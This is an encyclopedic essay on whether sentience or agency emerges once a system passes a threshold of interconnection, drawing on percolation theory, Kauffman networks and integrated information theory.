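# Whether agency or sentience emerges above a threshold of interconnection

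## What the claim says and what its terms mean

The interconnection hypothesis holds that a system of many parts begins to feel, or to act as a single agent, once enough connections link its parts. The parts might be neurons in a brain, ants in a colony, people in a country or computers on a network. Neuroscientists, physicists, a Jesuit priest and at least one novelist have put forward some version of this, and they have meant quite different things by it. The claim that a brain can't be conscious unless its regions exchange signals is fairly modest, and evidence for it does very little to support the much bolder claim that the telephone system will one day become conscious.

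At least five separate claims go under the same heading:

1. The sufficiency claim: enough interconnection is all it takes. Any system that has it feels, or acts as one agent, whatever its parts happen to be.
2. The necessity claim: no system feels or acts as one agent without enough interconnection, but it needs other things as well.
3. The jump claim: sentience or agency is absent below some level of interconnection and present above it.
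4. The steepening claim: the property exists in some degree all along, and merely grows faster around a certain level.
5. The peak claim: the property is greatest at a middle level of interconnection and declines again beyond it.

The sufficiency and necessity claims are about whether interconnection is enough for sentience or agency, or required for it. The jump, steepening and peak claims are about the shape of the curve we would get by plotting sentience or agency against interconnection, which nobody can yet do. Some of these claims are compatible. For example, interconnection could be necessary for sentience, and sentience could also jump as interconnection increases. Others conflict. If sentience peaks and then falls to nothing, some systems have too many connections to feel anything, so plain sufficiency is false. The claims would also be refuted by different evidence. A single densely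 connected system that feels nothing would refute sufficiency but not necessity. To refute necessity, someone would have to find a sentient system whose parts hardly interact.

### Sentience and agency

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences, in particular ones that feel good or bad. Agency is a system's capacity to pursue goals of its own by acting on its surroundings and adjusting when something gets in the way. Either can exist without the other, though they are easy to confuse because people usually have both.

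A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees and turns the heating up when someone opens a window. This is minimal agency at best, because it is doubtful that 20 degrees is a goal "of its own". A chess program is a better example of agency, since it finds another plan when its opponent blocks the first. Doing so doesn't require it to mind losing. In REM sleep, the stage in which people almost always dream, most of the body's muscles are paralysed and little gets in through the senses. A dreamer may be terrified even though she can do nothing to the room around her.

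In *Consciousness and complexity*, Sarasso, Casali and colleagues (2021) reviewed 182 studies that tried to tell conscious from unconscious states by the complexity of brain signals, meaning roughly how unified and how varied the activity is at the same time. They accept people's reports after waking from dreams or ketamine anaesthesia as evidence that those people were conscious while unresponsive. Complexity was high in both conditions, although the people could not act in either.

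Like most of the scientific literature, that review is about "consciousness", which Sarasso and colleagues define as the capacity for any kind of experience. A creature that saw colours but never felt good or bad would be conscious in their sense. A threshold for consciousness would therefore be relevant to where pleasure and suffering, the feelings most people care about, begin, but it would not fully settle the question.

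### Roads, towns and three kinds of connection

In a network of roads between five towns, each town is a node, and each road that joins two towns directly is an edge. A town's degree is the number of roads that leave it. If there are six roads, the mean degree is 2 × 6 / 5 = 2.4, since every road has two ends. In general, a network of N nodes and E edges has a mean degree of 2E/N, which is the simplest measure of how interconnected it is.

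The roads are the network's structural connectivity, its physical wiring. Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between what happens at different nodes, and it need not follow the roads. Traffic in two towns with no road between them can rise together at eight every morning because the working day starts at the same hour in both. A road blocked by snow is still part of the structure but carries no traffic. Causal connections are those through which events in one town change events in another. Interfering with the traffic makes them much easier to find, for example by sending a thousand extra cars into one town and seeing where queues form.

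*An information integration theory of consciousness* points out that an anatomical connection between two brain regions may or may not work at a given time, depending on illness and on the state of the brain. Two regions can also fluctuate together because a third drives both, and a researcher who only observes them may mistake this for integration. Sarasso and colleagues regard controlled disturbance of the brain as the ideal way to avoid this mistake, but 159 of the studies they reviewed relied on observation. So most of the evidence about interconnection and consciousness in living people concerns statistical dependence, from which researchers infer causation by various methods.

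Mean degree is also a crude measure. *Global excitability and network structure in the human brain* (2023) compared it with the spectral radius, a number computed from the whole table of connections that reflects how well connected a node's neighbours are. Networks that scored higher on either measure underwent a transition in their activity at a lower value of the quantity the researchers varied. Mean degree explained about four fifths of the variation in that value (r² = 0.796), and spectral radius explained more (r² = 0.885).

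### What counts as a threshold

Physicists describe a threshold using a control parameter, which they vary, and an order parameter, which they measure. For freezing water, the control parameter is temperature, and a suitable order parameter is the fraction of the water that has crystallized. As a glass of water cools from 20°C to 1°C, the order parameter stays at zero. If the water is then held a little below 0°C, the order parameter eventually rises to one. *Life at the edge* (Chialvo, 2018) emphasizes that the molecules and the laws they follow stay the same, and only their collective arrangement changes. This makes the analogy attractive to people who think sentience could arise from parts that have none.

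Water is a slightly misleading model, though, because it freezes abruptly. In hot iron, the atoms point in random directions and the magnetisation (the order parameter here) is zero. As the iron cools past a critical temperature, its magnetisation grows continuously from zero, steeply at first. The giant component, the connected cluster that comes to span a sizeable share of a large network, grows in the same way in the standard models. If sentience emerged this way, it would begin at an exact point, and a system just past that point would have almost none of it.

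The peak claim also comes from the example of iron. Chialvo points to the patterns the atoms form, which are uniform when the iron is cold, fine-grained noise when it is hot, and a jumble of islands of every size at the critical temperature. The order parameter rises steadily as the metal cools, but the pattern is most complex at the critical temperature. He thinks brains work the same way. If every neuron fired together, the result would be an epileptic seizure, and if each fired at random, no information would pass between them. Road traffic has a similar peak, since the flow of cars past a point rises with the number of cars until a jam forms.

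He thinks the conscious state is this middle, critical state, but that a critical system need not be conscious. He therefore accepts the peak and necessity claims and rejects sufficiency. His evidence comes partly from scans of people at rest, in which he took the size of the largest cluster of active sites as the order parameter and the total number of active sites as a stand-in for the control parameter. Cluster size plotted against the number of active sites gave an S-shaped curve, and the brain spent most of its time near the steep part, where cluster size also varied most. This is decent evidence that resting brains sit near a transition, but because everyone in the scanner was awake, it can't by itself tie the transition to consciousness.

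Chialvo argues that the brain can pass from one regime to another without any change in its wiring, because the correlation between regions changes instead. This complicates the hypothesis as people usually state it. If he is right, the control parameter is something other than the number of connections, and two brains with identical wiring could lie on opposite sides of the threshold.

### Weak and strong emergence

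People who hold the hypothesis nearly always say that sentience or agency "emerges", a word with two meanings. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a high-level phenomenon weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the rules that govern the parts, and strongly emergent when truths about it cannot be deduced from truths about the parts, even in principle. His example of weak emergence is the glider, a small shape that moves across the grid in the Game of Life, a computer simulation in which each square switches on or off according to its neighbours. No rule describes gliders, but a person can deduce from the rules and the starting position that one will form.

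Strong emergence is a much larger claim. In the philosopher C. D. Broad's classic 1925 version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, no one could deduce the properties of a whole even from complete knowledge of its components in isolation or in other wholes. Applied to networks, that would mean that no amount of study of sparse networks could reveal what happens in a dense one. According to the encyclopedia, many philosophers resist strong emergence because, unlike weak emergence, it is incompatible with physicalism, the thesis that physical facts wholly constitute and determine everything in nature.

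The hypothesis about agency requires only weak emergence. Whether a thousand ants move as one is a question about behaviour, and in principle one could compute the answer from what each ant does. Sentience is harder because it may require strong emergence. Chalmers thinks there is "exactly one clear case" of strong emergence, which is consciousness. He argues that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of brains could not deduce what it is like to see red, and that one can coherently describe a world physically identical to this one in which nobody experiences anything. Physicalists still dispute his conclusion.

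The point at which a spanning cluster forms can be deduced mathematically, just as a glider can be deduced from the rules of the Game of Life, but nobody has deduced that a network past that point feels anything. A physicalist who holds the hypothesis has to say that feeling is some form of organisation that appears there, and explain why. Someone who agrees with Chalmers can instead add a basic law of nature that links the threshold to experience. Chalmers thinks that laws connecting physical states with experience exist, so a law with a threshold in it would be coherent, but it would be an additional assumption that network theory could not supply.

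### Where the idea came from

The best-known early source is *The Phenomenon of Man* by Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist. He wrote it in the 1930s, and it was published after his death, in French in 1955 and in English in 1959. According to EBSCO's reference summary, *The Phenomenon of Man by Pierre Teilhard de Chardin*, his law of complexity and consciousness holds that the more complicated and organised a structure is, the more developed the consciousness within it. He believed that all matter has such an interior, so he was not claiming that feeling begins at a threshold. His thresholds are for reflection, meaning thought that can take itself as an object, and the book's table of contents lists one for the individual, one for the species and one for the whole planet.

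The modern idea descends from Teilhard's planetary threshold. His diagram in *The Phyletic Structure of the Human Group* marks a lower critical point for individual reflection and an upper one, which he labelled conjectural, for collective reflection. In *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences* he expected humanity to reach the upper point once it was as technically and intellectually coherent as possible. He borrowed the vocabulary of phase transitions but gave no measurable order parameter.

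The machine version of the claim comes from fiction. In Arthur C. Clarke's short story "Dial F for Frankenstein", which History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"* dates to 1961, a telephone network grows more interconnected until it behaves like a newborn baby and wrecks the financial, transport and military systems it takes over. Markoff (2009), in *The Coming Superbrain*, traced to this story the idea that a self-aware system might arise spontaneously from billions of linked computers, a possibility that the neuroscientist Christof Koch has entertained for the Internet. In this version of the claim, interconnection alone is sufficient. The plot blurs the difference between agency and sentience, since seizing the banks is agency and a network could do that without feeling anything.

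The dynamic core hypothesis, proposed in *Consciousness and complexity* (Tononi and Edelman, 1998), is far more careful. Tononi and Edelman started from introspection, observing that every experience is unified and is one of an enormous number the person might have had instead. They concluded that a group of neurons contributes to experience only while it belongs to a cluster that meets two conditions. The cluster must form within hundreds of milliseconds, with its members interacting much more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain, and it must be capable of a very large number of different activity patterns. The core is called "dynamic" because its membership shifts from moment to moment. It is held together by reentry, which *Reentry* (Edelman and Gally, 2013) defines as the ongoing exchange of signals along fibres that run in both directions between brain areas.

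Each condition rules out cases that the other would allow. During a seizure or dreamless sleep, much of the cortex can be active in step, but the patterns are stereotyped, so the repertoire is small. Unconnected neurons firing at random would produce great variety but no integration. Tononi and Edelman therefore proposed a measure, neural complexity, that rises only when integration and variety occur together. (Tononi later replaced it with Φ, which is based on causes instead of correlations.) They also predicted that the cerebellum would contribute little to experience because its wiring has the wrong architecture. Consciousness could also vanish while the wiring stayed intact, they predicted, if changes in how neurons function broke up the cluster.

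All of this is a necessity claim, and it has held up well. Sarasso and colleagues report that every study they found comparing conscious with unconscious conditions supported the link with complexity. That unanimity is a little suspicious, because a search for papers on complexity measures will mostly find papers by people for whom the measures worked. Even taken at face value, the finding concerns human brains, which share many features besides interconnection.

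### What a confirmed threshold would change

A being has moral status if what happens to it matters for its own sake, and on many ethical views sentience confers that status. If researchers confirmed a threshold, the moral consequences would depend heavily on whether it was necessary or sufficient for sentience. If it was necessary, anything below it could be ruled out as a candidate for moral status, while anything above it would remain an open question. A sufficient threshold would add candidates, perhaps including systems that nobody had thought to worry about, whether or not they had faces or nervous systems.

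The shape of the curve matters just as much. An abrupt jump, like that of freezing water, would give lawmakers a line they could use. If sentience began sharply but grew from nothing, as magnetisation does in iron, there would still be a line, but a system just over it might have very little at stake. Under the steepening claim there is no line, and the practical question is how much weight to give a small amount of feeling. Under the peak claim, adding connections to a system could remove its sentience.

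Doctors already face a related question when they diagnose disorders of consciousness after severe brain injury, and Sarasso and colleagues note that several international guidelines recommend complexity measures for this purpose. Nobody doubts that these patients have moral status, but a complexity score bears on whether they are conscious and can suffer or hear their family. Clinicians can trust the score because they first checked it against people who were able to report their experience. No such check exists for an ant colony or a computer network. A threshold for agency would be easier to confirm in those cases because behaviour can be observed, and regulators could use it to decide which systems to treat as actors that might resist interference. If moral status rests on sentience, however, agency alone would not be a reason to treat those systems kindly.

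## How a network becomes connected at a critical point

The best-understood threshold in network theory appears in random networks. The standard model starts with n nodes and no edges, then joins each possible pair of nodes with the same small probability p. Every node has n − 1 possible partners, so the mean degree, c, is (n − 1)p. With 10,000 nodes, a mean degree of 1 takes about 5,000 edges out of almost 50 million possible ones. The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi studied this model in papers published between 1959 and 1961 and found that a giant component forms precisely when c passes 1, as Newman explains in *Random graphs as models of networks*.

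### Why the threshold is one connection per node

The textbook chapter *Introduction to graphs* explains why the critical point is an average of 1 neighbour per node. If a node has c neighbours on average, and each of those leads on average to c more, the expected number of nodes k steps from a starting node is c^k. If c is 0.9, this number shrinks by a tenth at every step, and the expected cluster size is about 10 nodes, whether the network has ten thousand nodes or a billion. If c is 1.1, the number grows by a tenth at every step, and the growth slows only when the network starts to run out of new nodes. A particular cluster can still stop growing early by chance, for example if the starting node has no neighbours.

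The same kind of bad luck determines how big the giant component is. Let S be the share of nodes inside it. A node is outside only if it has no edge to any node inside. There are about nS nodes inside, and our node has an edge to each of them with probability c/n, so on average it has cS such edges. Because the edges occur independently, the chance that it has none at all is (1 − c/n)^(nS), which approaches exp(−cS) as the network grows. This chance must equal the share of nodes outside, 1 − S. Therefore

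S = 1 − exp(−cS).

S = 0 always solves this equation. When c is 1 or less, it is the only solution, because the right-hand side starts at zero with slope c and then bends downwards, so it never rises above S. When c is more than 1, the right-hand side rises faster than S at first and more slowly later, and the value at which the two meet again is the size of the giant component. This size is about 0.18 at c = 1.1, 0.58 at c = 1.5 and 0.80 at c = 2.

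Ray Solomonoff and Anatol Rapoport, at the University of Chicago, got that last figure before Erdős and Rényi had published anything on the subject. In *Connectivity of random nets* (1951), they estimated what share of a randomly wired net of neurons a typical neuron could reach, which was about 0.8 when each neuron had two axons. They pointed out that the same number describes how far an epidemic could spread.

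Just past the threshold, S is roughly 2(c − 1), so a network with 1% more edges than the threshold requires has a giant component containing about 2% of its nodes. The onset is gradual, like that of magnetisation in cooling iron. Many nodes can remain isolated even in a network with a giant component. At c = 1, 37% of the nodes have no edges, and at c = 2 about 14% still have none.

The transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large network. Below the threshold, the largest cluster grows with the logarithm of n, and above it in proportion to n. At the threshold, c = 1, its size is of order n^(2/3), which is around 460 nodes out of 10,000 (nearly 5%) or around a million out of a billion (0.1%). The blurred region around the threshold also narrows as networks grow. Its width is of order n^(−1/3), according to *The probability of unusually large components in the near-critical Erdős-Rényi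 graph* (2016), or about 0.05 for 10,000 nodes and 0.001 for a billion. Inside this region, as Nachmias and Peres (2018) explain in *Component sizes of the random graph outside the scaling window*, the size of the largest cluster doesn't settle near any one value, so it can differ considerably between two networks built by the same rules.

The nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* has 282 neurons in Newman's table. In a random network of that size, the transition would be blurred by about 0.15 on either side of c = 1. If sentience depended on such a threshold, it would have no exact starting point in a small nervous system.

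### Other kinds of connection have other thresholds

Most synapses carry signals in only one direction. In a directed network, one node may be able to reach another that can't reach it. Two nodes belong to the same strongly connected component if each can reach the other by following edges forwards.

If direction is ignored, a giant component appears once nodes have an average of 0.5 outgoing edges (a mean degree of 1). A giant strongly connected component requires an average of one outgoing edge. At an average of 0.75, 58% of the nodes form a single cluster if direction is ignored, but a signal from a typical node can reach only about three others.

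Barbosa, Donangelo and Souza explain in *Directed cycles and related structures in random graphs* that a node in the giant strongly connected component must be able to reach a large part of the network and be reachable from a large part of it. Past the higher threshold, each condition holds with probability S and the two are nearly independent, so the component contains a share S² of the nodes. That share is 3% when nodes have an average of 1.1 outgoing edges and about 63% when they have an average of 2. The researchers' simulations with 10,000 nodes agreed with the formula.

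Two-way reachability is also easier to destroy. In a random network with two outgoing edges per node, removing half the edges at random eliminates the giant strongly connected component, while the giant component that ignores edge direction survives until three quarters are gone. The dynamic core hypothesis relies on reentry, so the stricter threshold is the relevant one for it.

A k-core is stricter in another way. It is what remains, if anything, after deleting every node with fewer than k connections, then any nodes those deletions leave with fewer than k, and so on until every remaining node has at least k. Pittel, Spencer and Wormald, in *Sudden Emergence of a Giant k-Core in a Random Graph*, proved that for k of 3 or more, the k-core appears suddenly at a large size as the mean degree rises. A large random network almost certainly has no 3-core just below a mean degree of about 3.35,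 but just above that, it has one containing about 27% of the nodes. The 4-core appears at 5.14 with 43% of the nodes, and the 5-core at 6.81 with 55%.

The jump occurs because members of a 3-core depend on one another to stay in. Suppose a share q of neighbours reliably stay. A reliable neighbour needs at least two reliable neighbours of its own, besides the node it supports. In a random network, q must then equal the probability of having at least two reliable neighbours when the average number is cq. For small q, that probability is roughly (cq)²/2, which is much smaller than q, so a small amount of mutual support collapses to nothing. Mutual support persists only if q is large. For a 2-core, one reliable neighbour is enough, so the equation becomes the one for the giant component and the onset is gradual.

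By the time a 3-core appears, the ordinary giant component already includes 96% of the network. Someone who thinks sentience begins abruptly could therefore appeal to k-cores, which researchers have looked for in brain scans, but would have to explain why this kind of mutual support should matter for feeling. The jump also doesn't happen in every network. *The k-core and branching processes* describes a network with a few very well-connected hubs in which the k-core grows smoothly from zero.

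Hubs affect the ordinary threshold too. Newman shows that in a random network with any given distribution of degrees, the giant component appears when an average node has more second neighbours than first neighbours. If nine nodes in ten have one connection each and the tenth has three, the mean degree is 1.2, but there is no giant component because most paths end almost immediately. The mean degree alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a network has crossed its threshold.

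### Kauffman's networks

The discussion so far covers where signals could go, but not what nodes do when a signal arrives. Stuart Kauffman introduced a model in 1969 that includes this, which Drossel (2007) describes in *Random Boolean Networks*. Each node is either on or off and receives input from K other nodes chosen at random. It has a randomly chosen rule that sets its next state for every combination of inputs. With two inputs there are four combinations, so there are 16 possible rules, including "switch on if both inputs are on" and "stay off whatever happens". All the nodes update at the same time. Because the network has a finite number of states, it must eventually return to an earlier one, and it then repeats the same cycle for ever.

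An unbiased rule sets a node's output for each combination of inputs by a coin toss, so changing one input alters the output half the time. Each node feeds K others on average, so flipping one node causes an average of K/2 flips at the next step. If K is less than 2, disturbances die out and the network is called frozen. If K is more than 2, they multiply, and two copies of the network that began in almost the same state become very different. This network is called chaotic. The boundary is at K = 2, where each flip causes one more on average.

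This is the same argument about neighbours of neighbours, applied to changes instead of edges. *Boolean Dynamics of Kauffman Models with a Scale-Free Network* therefore describes the critical point as a percolation of information, where the effective connectivity is about 1 even though each node has two inputs.

The boundary moves if the rules are biased. When a rule gives "on" with probability p, a flipped input changes the output with probability 2p(1 − p), so the critical number of inputs becomes 1/[2p(1 − p)]. Zertuche (2012), in *Phase Transition in NK-Kauffman Networks and its Correction for Boolean Irreducibility*, credits this result to Derrida and his colleagues in 1986. In a network with five inputs per node and unbiased rules, each flip causes 2.5 more on average, and the network is chaotic. If the rules give "on" nine times out of ten, each flip in a network with the same wiring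 causes only 0.9 more on average, and the network is frozen.

Kauffman treated the nodes as genes and the cycles as cell types, and suggested that living things sit at the boundary, "at the edge of chaos". Two early findings seemed to support him, but both turned out to be wrong. In his simulations at K = 2, the number of cycles grew as the square root of the number of nodes, and biologists' data suggested that the number of cell types grew as the square root of the number of genes. Drossel reports that the number of cycles in fact grows faster than any power of the network's size, and that genome sequencing overturned the old gene counts. This is a good reason to be careful when a critical network appears to match something in biology.

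The value of 2 is also specific to the model. Networks whose nodes add up their inputs and compare the total with a threshold, as neurons roughly do, reach the boundary at fewer than two inputs per node, according to *Criticality in Random Threshold Networks*. Networks that are not random may not fall clearly on either side of the boundary. *Perturbation propagation in random and evolved Boolean networks* (2009) gives examples that combine frozen and chaotic features.

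### A study of cascades from December 2025

In *Functional Percolation*, a single-author preprint, Wilkerson (2025) investigated whether anything useful begins to happen at the structural threshold itself. He used random networks of 10,000 nodes, chose five nodes as inputs, and held each on or off, going through all 32 combinations. For each combination, he let activity spread, with nodes switching on once a tenth of their neighbours were on, and recorded which nodes ended up active. Each node's pattern of responses across the 32 combinations is a function of the inputs, and there are about 4.3 billion possible functions of five inputs. He then varied the mean degree.

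Four measures rose sharply near a mean degree of 1. Two were the number of different functions the network produced and the complexity of the typical function, meaning how many inputs one must check to know its output. The third, output entropy, measures how varied and evenly balanced the responses are. It peaked slightly above the threshold and then fell modestly. The fourth, transfer entropy, measures how much one node's past helps to predict another's future. It kept rising as the number of connections increased.

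Wilkerson calls the coincidence "functional percolation". He claims that networks near the threshold offer the best trade-off between complex functions and diverse ones, and he proposes this as a possible unifying mechanism in physical, biological and artificial systems. He does not claim that it explains general-purpose computation or learning, and he does not discuss experience.

The simulation supports a weaker claim than this. With a threshold of a tenth, any node with fewer than ten neighbours switches on when one neighbour does. When the mean degree is near 1, practically every node has fewer than ten neighbours. Activity therefore spreads to every node it can reach, and a node is on whenever at least one of the inputs that can reach it is on. This simple rule allows at most 32 of the 4.3 billion possible functions. The measures were almost certain to change at the percolation threshold,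 because near that threshold the model is equivalent to percolation. A better test of whether function in general depends on the giant component would use higher thresholds, or inhibitory connections that let one node switch another off.

### From signals to minds

In a network with a giant component, a signal that starts in that component could reach a sizeable share of the network's nodes. We can't infer from this whether the signal serves a goal or anything feels it.

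Reachability is at least relevant to agency, because a system that adjusts when obstructed needs feedback, and a strongly connected component contains closed loops that could carry it. But many loops serve no goal, and feedback can also run outside the network, as when the heating controlled by a thermostat warms the air around its sensor.

One difficulty for the hypothesis about sentience is that nearly every known network is past the threshold. In Newman's table, the worm's nervous system has a mean degree of 14.0. The directors of America's 1,000 largest companies, with an edge between any two who sit on the same board, have a mean degree of 14.4, and the power grid of the western United States has 2.7. Newman observes that almost all the networks people have studied seem to have a giant component, although this may be because researchers rarely map things that have little to do with one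 another. If crossing the percolation threshold were sufficient for sentience, the power grid would be a strong candidate, which few people who hold the hypothesis would want to accept.

The human brain is much further past the threshold. A human neuron has thousands of synapses, but suppose many lead to the same partners and the mean degree is only 1,000. In a random network, the share of nodes outside the giant component would then be exp(−1000), which is effectively zero for any brain that could exist. Bringing the network back down to the threshold would require cutting 999 of every 1,000 connections at random. Real neurons connect mainly to their neighbours, so the exact figure for a brain would be different. Still, a sleeping person keeps nearly all of her synapses. Someone in a coma after an overdose of sedatives can wake up when the drug wears off, long before new wiring could have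 grown. A severe head injury destroys connections, sometimes a great many, but a comatose patient's remaining neurons still have far more than one connection each.

The density of wiring therefore can't be what separates conscious from unconscious states. A certain density may still be necessary for consciousness, but that would explain nothing about sleep or coma, since the brain has that density in both.

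Supporters of the hypothesis can reply that this argument counts the wrong edges. In their view, the edges that matter are the causal connections active at a given moment, which can change while the synapses stay the same. Kauffman's networks show that this is possible in principle, because a network with five inputs per node can be either frozen or chaotic. People under anaesthesia could then lose consciousness because their active connections fall below the threshold, even though their synapses remain intact.

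Tian and Sun (2022), in *Percolation may explain efficiency, robustness, and economy of the brain*, studied percolation using a map of 23,008 neurons in a fruit fly's brain, with 635,761 directed links between pairs, or about 28 outgoing partners per neuron. They kept the wiring fixed and varied the share of synapses that were excitatory, meaning that they make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, rather than inhibitory. For each share, they simulated how often linked neurons would be active together and drew a functional edge between any two that were. As the excitatory share rose, the functional network went through a percolation transition at a ratio of three excitatory synapses to seven inhibitory ones.

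So the same wiring can lie on either side of a threshold, as the reply requires. But the evidence comes from a simulation. The map did not show which synapses were excitatory, so Tian and Sun assigned them at random. Also, two neurons can be active together without either influencing the other. Tian and Sun studied how efficiently and robustly the brain passes information around, and their study gives no reason to think that a fly below the transition would feel less than one above it.

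The reply also makes connectedness depend on the period over which active influences are counted. One of Newman's examples shows the same problem in a social network. A network that links people who have spoken in the last 60 seconds is probably too sparse for a giant component, but one that links people who have ever spoken certainly has one. Similarly, the same sleeping brain might be in fragments over a tenth of a second and connected over ten minutes. Tononi and Edelman's dynamic core has a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds. Anyone who applies the threshold to influences instead of synapses also needs to choose a period, and to have a reason for the choice other than that it gives the right answer for sleep.

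Even with the right period, a giant component of active influences would not be enough for sentience. One presumably forms during a generalised seizure, when the person is usually unconscious.

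## Integrated information as a measure of interconnection

Integrated information theory (IIT) is the most detailed attempt to say which kind of interconnection matters for consciousness. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed it in 2004, and he and his colleagues have revised it several times since. It measures how much of a system's influence over its own past and future would disappear if the system were cut into parts, rather than how many connections the system has.

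### From experience to cause and effect

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, present the current version. They begin with experience itself and look for properties that every conceivable experience has. Besides the fact that experience exists, they find five, which they call axioms:

- Intrinsicality: an experience exists for the one who has it.
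- Information: it is this particular experience and no other.
- Integration: it is a single whole. Nobody sees the left half of a room separately from the right half.
- Exclusion: it has definite borders. It may include the bed and the white wall in front of me, but not the wall behind my head.
- Composition: it has a structure, such as a body lying on a bed that stands in a room.

They then turn each axiom into a requirement on physical systems. In their view, to exist physically is to have cause-effect power, the ability to change other things and be changed by them. A conscious system must have this power over itself and exercise it in a specific way, as one whole with definite borders. Its subsets must have such power too.

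Albantakis and colleagues hold that these requirements are both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. They argue for sufficiency by claiming that we can conceive of experiences that lack any other property, so no other property is essential to experience. This argument is weak because experience could depend on something that introspection doesn't reveal. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, concede that nobody has proved that the axioms lead to only one set of physical requirements.

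In IIT, mood is one of the properties that an experience can lack, so a system could satisfy every requirement of the theory and never feel good or bad. Because the theory is about consciousness in general, a high score on its measures would not establish sentience.

### Finding the weakest cut

Suppose two units, A and B, can each be on or off, and each copies the other's state at every step. If A is on and B is off, then A will certainly be off and B on at the next step. If all four current states were equally likely, that outcome would have a probability of 1/4. Albantakis and colleagues measure the pair's power over its next state as

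p × log₂(p / p₀),

where p is the probability of the next state given the current one, and p₀ is its probability by chance. For our pair, this comes to 1 × log₂(1 / 0.25) = 2. A similar calculation covers the pair's past.

The p in front of the logarithm lowers the result when the next state is unpredictable. If we add a third unit that switches on or off at random, no next state of the three units has a probability above 1/2, compared with 1/8 by chance. The result is 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.125) = 1. A system can therefore have less power over itself than a smaller system inside it.

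The next step is the cut. If coin tosses replace the signals between A and B, the probability of the expected state falls from 1 to 1/4, and the loss is again 1 × log₂(1 / 0.25) = 2. Larger systems offer many possible cuts, some of which block signals in only one direction. The theory uses the cut that does the least damage relative to the most that a cut of that kind could do, because a system is only as unified as its weakest division. The loss at that cut, for the past or the future, whichever is smaller, is the system's integrated information, or system φ. Our pair's system φ is 2. (Cutting one direction loses 1 out of a possible 1, and cutting both loses 2 out of a possible 2. When cuts tie like this, the theory takes the larger loss.)

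Every set of units in a network has its own system φ. Under the theory's exclusion rule, where sets overlap, only the one with the highest value is conscious, and it is called a complex.

The last step is to calculate Φ. For each subset of units in the complex, one works out what the subset, as a whole, specifies about causes and effects inside the complex. Each cause-effect pair is a "distinction", and the overlaps between distinctions are "relations". Φ is the total integrated information of the distinctions and relations. In IIT 4.0, system φ determines a conscious system's borders, and Φ measures how much consciousness the system has.

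IIT is linked to the percolation thresholds of random networks because a set of several units has a system φ of zero unless it is strongly connected. In a large random network, a complex therefore can't include a sizeable share of the nodes until they average one outgoing edge each. Above that minimum, φ still depends heavily on how the nodes are wired.

### Three pairs of units

The full calculation requires knowing what a system would do from every possible state. Researchers who have only a record of its activity often use a simpler measure, known as "whole minus sum". *Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity* (2021) describes it as how much better a system predicts its own future when taken as a whole than when taken as two separate parts. For two units,

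φ = I(whole past; whole present) − I(A's past; A's present) − I(B's past; B's present).

I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another.

When all four states of the pair that copy each other are equally likely, the past of the whole determines the present of both units, which gives 2 bits of information. A's own past gives no information about A's present, because A copied B, and the same is true of B. So φ = 2 − 0 − 0 = 2 bits.

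If each unit instead copies only itself, the whole still predicts 2 bits, but each unit predicts its own state perfectly, so φ = 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. Both pairs have two units and two connections, counting a unit's connection to itself, so the difference in φ comes from the pattern of connections.

In the third pair, the units are locked in the same state, either both on or both off, with equal probability. There is only 1 bit to predict, and the whole and each unit alone all predict it. The result is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

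A system can't be less integrated than two unconnected parts, so a negative value looks absurd, and some researchers have rejected the measure because of it. *Beyond integrated information* (2019) explains that when both units carry the same information, the measure subtracts it twice, although the whole contains it only once. Adding it back once gives the locked pair a score of 0. The problem can also be harder to spot. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) shows that equal amounts of synergy (information available only from the parts together) and redundancy (information available from each part) cancel out, so a system with both can score zero, as if it had neither.

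A deeper problem with the locked pair is that a record of its activity doesn't show how its units are wired. If A and B start in the same state, they stay locked whether each copies the other or each copies only itself. The two records would be identical, so any measure calculated from the record alone must be the same for both wirings. If someone forces A on and B off, units that copy each other swap states, while units that copy themselves stay as they are. The full theory's measure is 2 for the mutual copiers and 0 for the self-copiers because it is calculated from what would happen after every such intervention.

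The score also depends on the period between "past" and "present". After two steps, each mutual copier is back in its original state, so over that period the pair looks like two self-copiers and scores 0. Anyone who applies a threshold to active influences must also choose a period. IIT at least has a principled rule, which is to use the period and unit size that give the highest system φ.

### Six units wired in different ways

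Albantakis and colleagues calculated the full measures for five networks of six units. The networks were all in the same state, and the weights of each unit's incoming connections added up to 1, so differences in the results came from how the connections were arranged.

In one network, all signals passed through a single hub, and the largest complex contained only two units. This is because the hub mixes its inputs, so many different earlier states lead to the same current state. The network is still well connected by most ordinary standards, since a signal can get from any unit to any other in two steps. A network of three weakly linked pairs split into three complexes, one for each pair.

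A ring in which each unit copied its neighbour formed a single complex of all six units, with a system φ of 1.74. Its Φ was only 7.65 because, without cross-connections, groups of units could not specify anything together. A lattice whose units had different but partly overlapping inputs and outputs also formed a complex of six. It had 27 of the 63 possible distinctions, more than 1.5 million relations and a Φ of 11,452, about 1,500 times the ring's.

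These results count against any version of the interconnection hypothesis that uses only the number or total strength of connections. They also supply IIT's explanation of why people who lose most of the cerebellum, which contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, report no loss of consciousness. According to Tononi and Koch, the cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently, like the three pairs, whereas the cortex is more like the lattice.

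*Carving Nature at Its Joints*, which defends a rival theory, objects that the cortex has connections to nearly every part of the brain, so the cerebellum can't be separate from the conscious system as exclusion requires. This seems to misread the rule. In IIT, two systems overlap only if they share units, and systems can be connected without sharing any. A better objection is that nobody can compute Φ for a cerebellum or a cortex, so IIT's explanation relies on an analogy with networks of six units.

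### No minimum amount

IIT sets no minimum Φ for consciousness, so any complex with a value above zero has some experience. Tononi and Koch accept that this includes a circuit made of one light sensor and one memory element. In Scientific American's *A "Complex" Theory of Consciousness*, Koch extended an early version of the theory to a single proton, whose three quarks would give it a tiny Φ.

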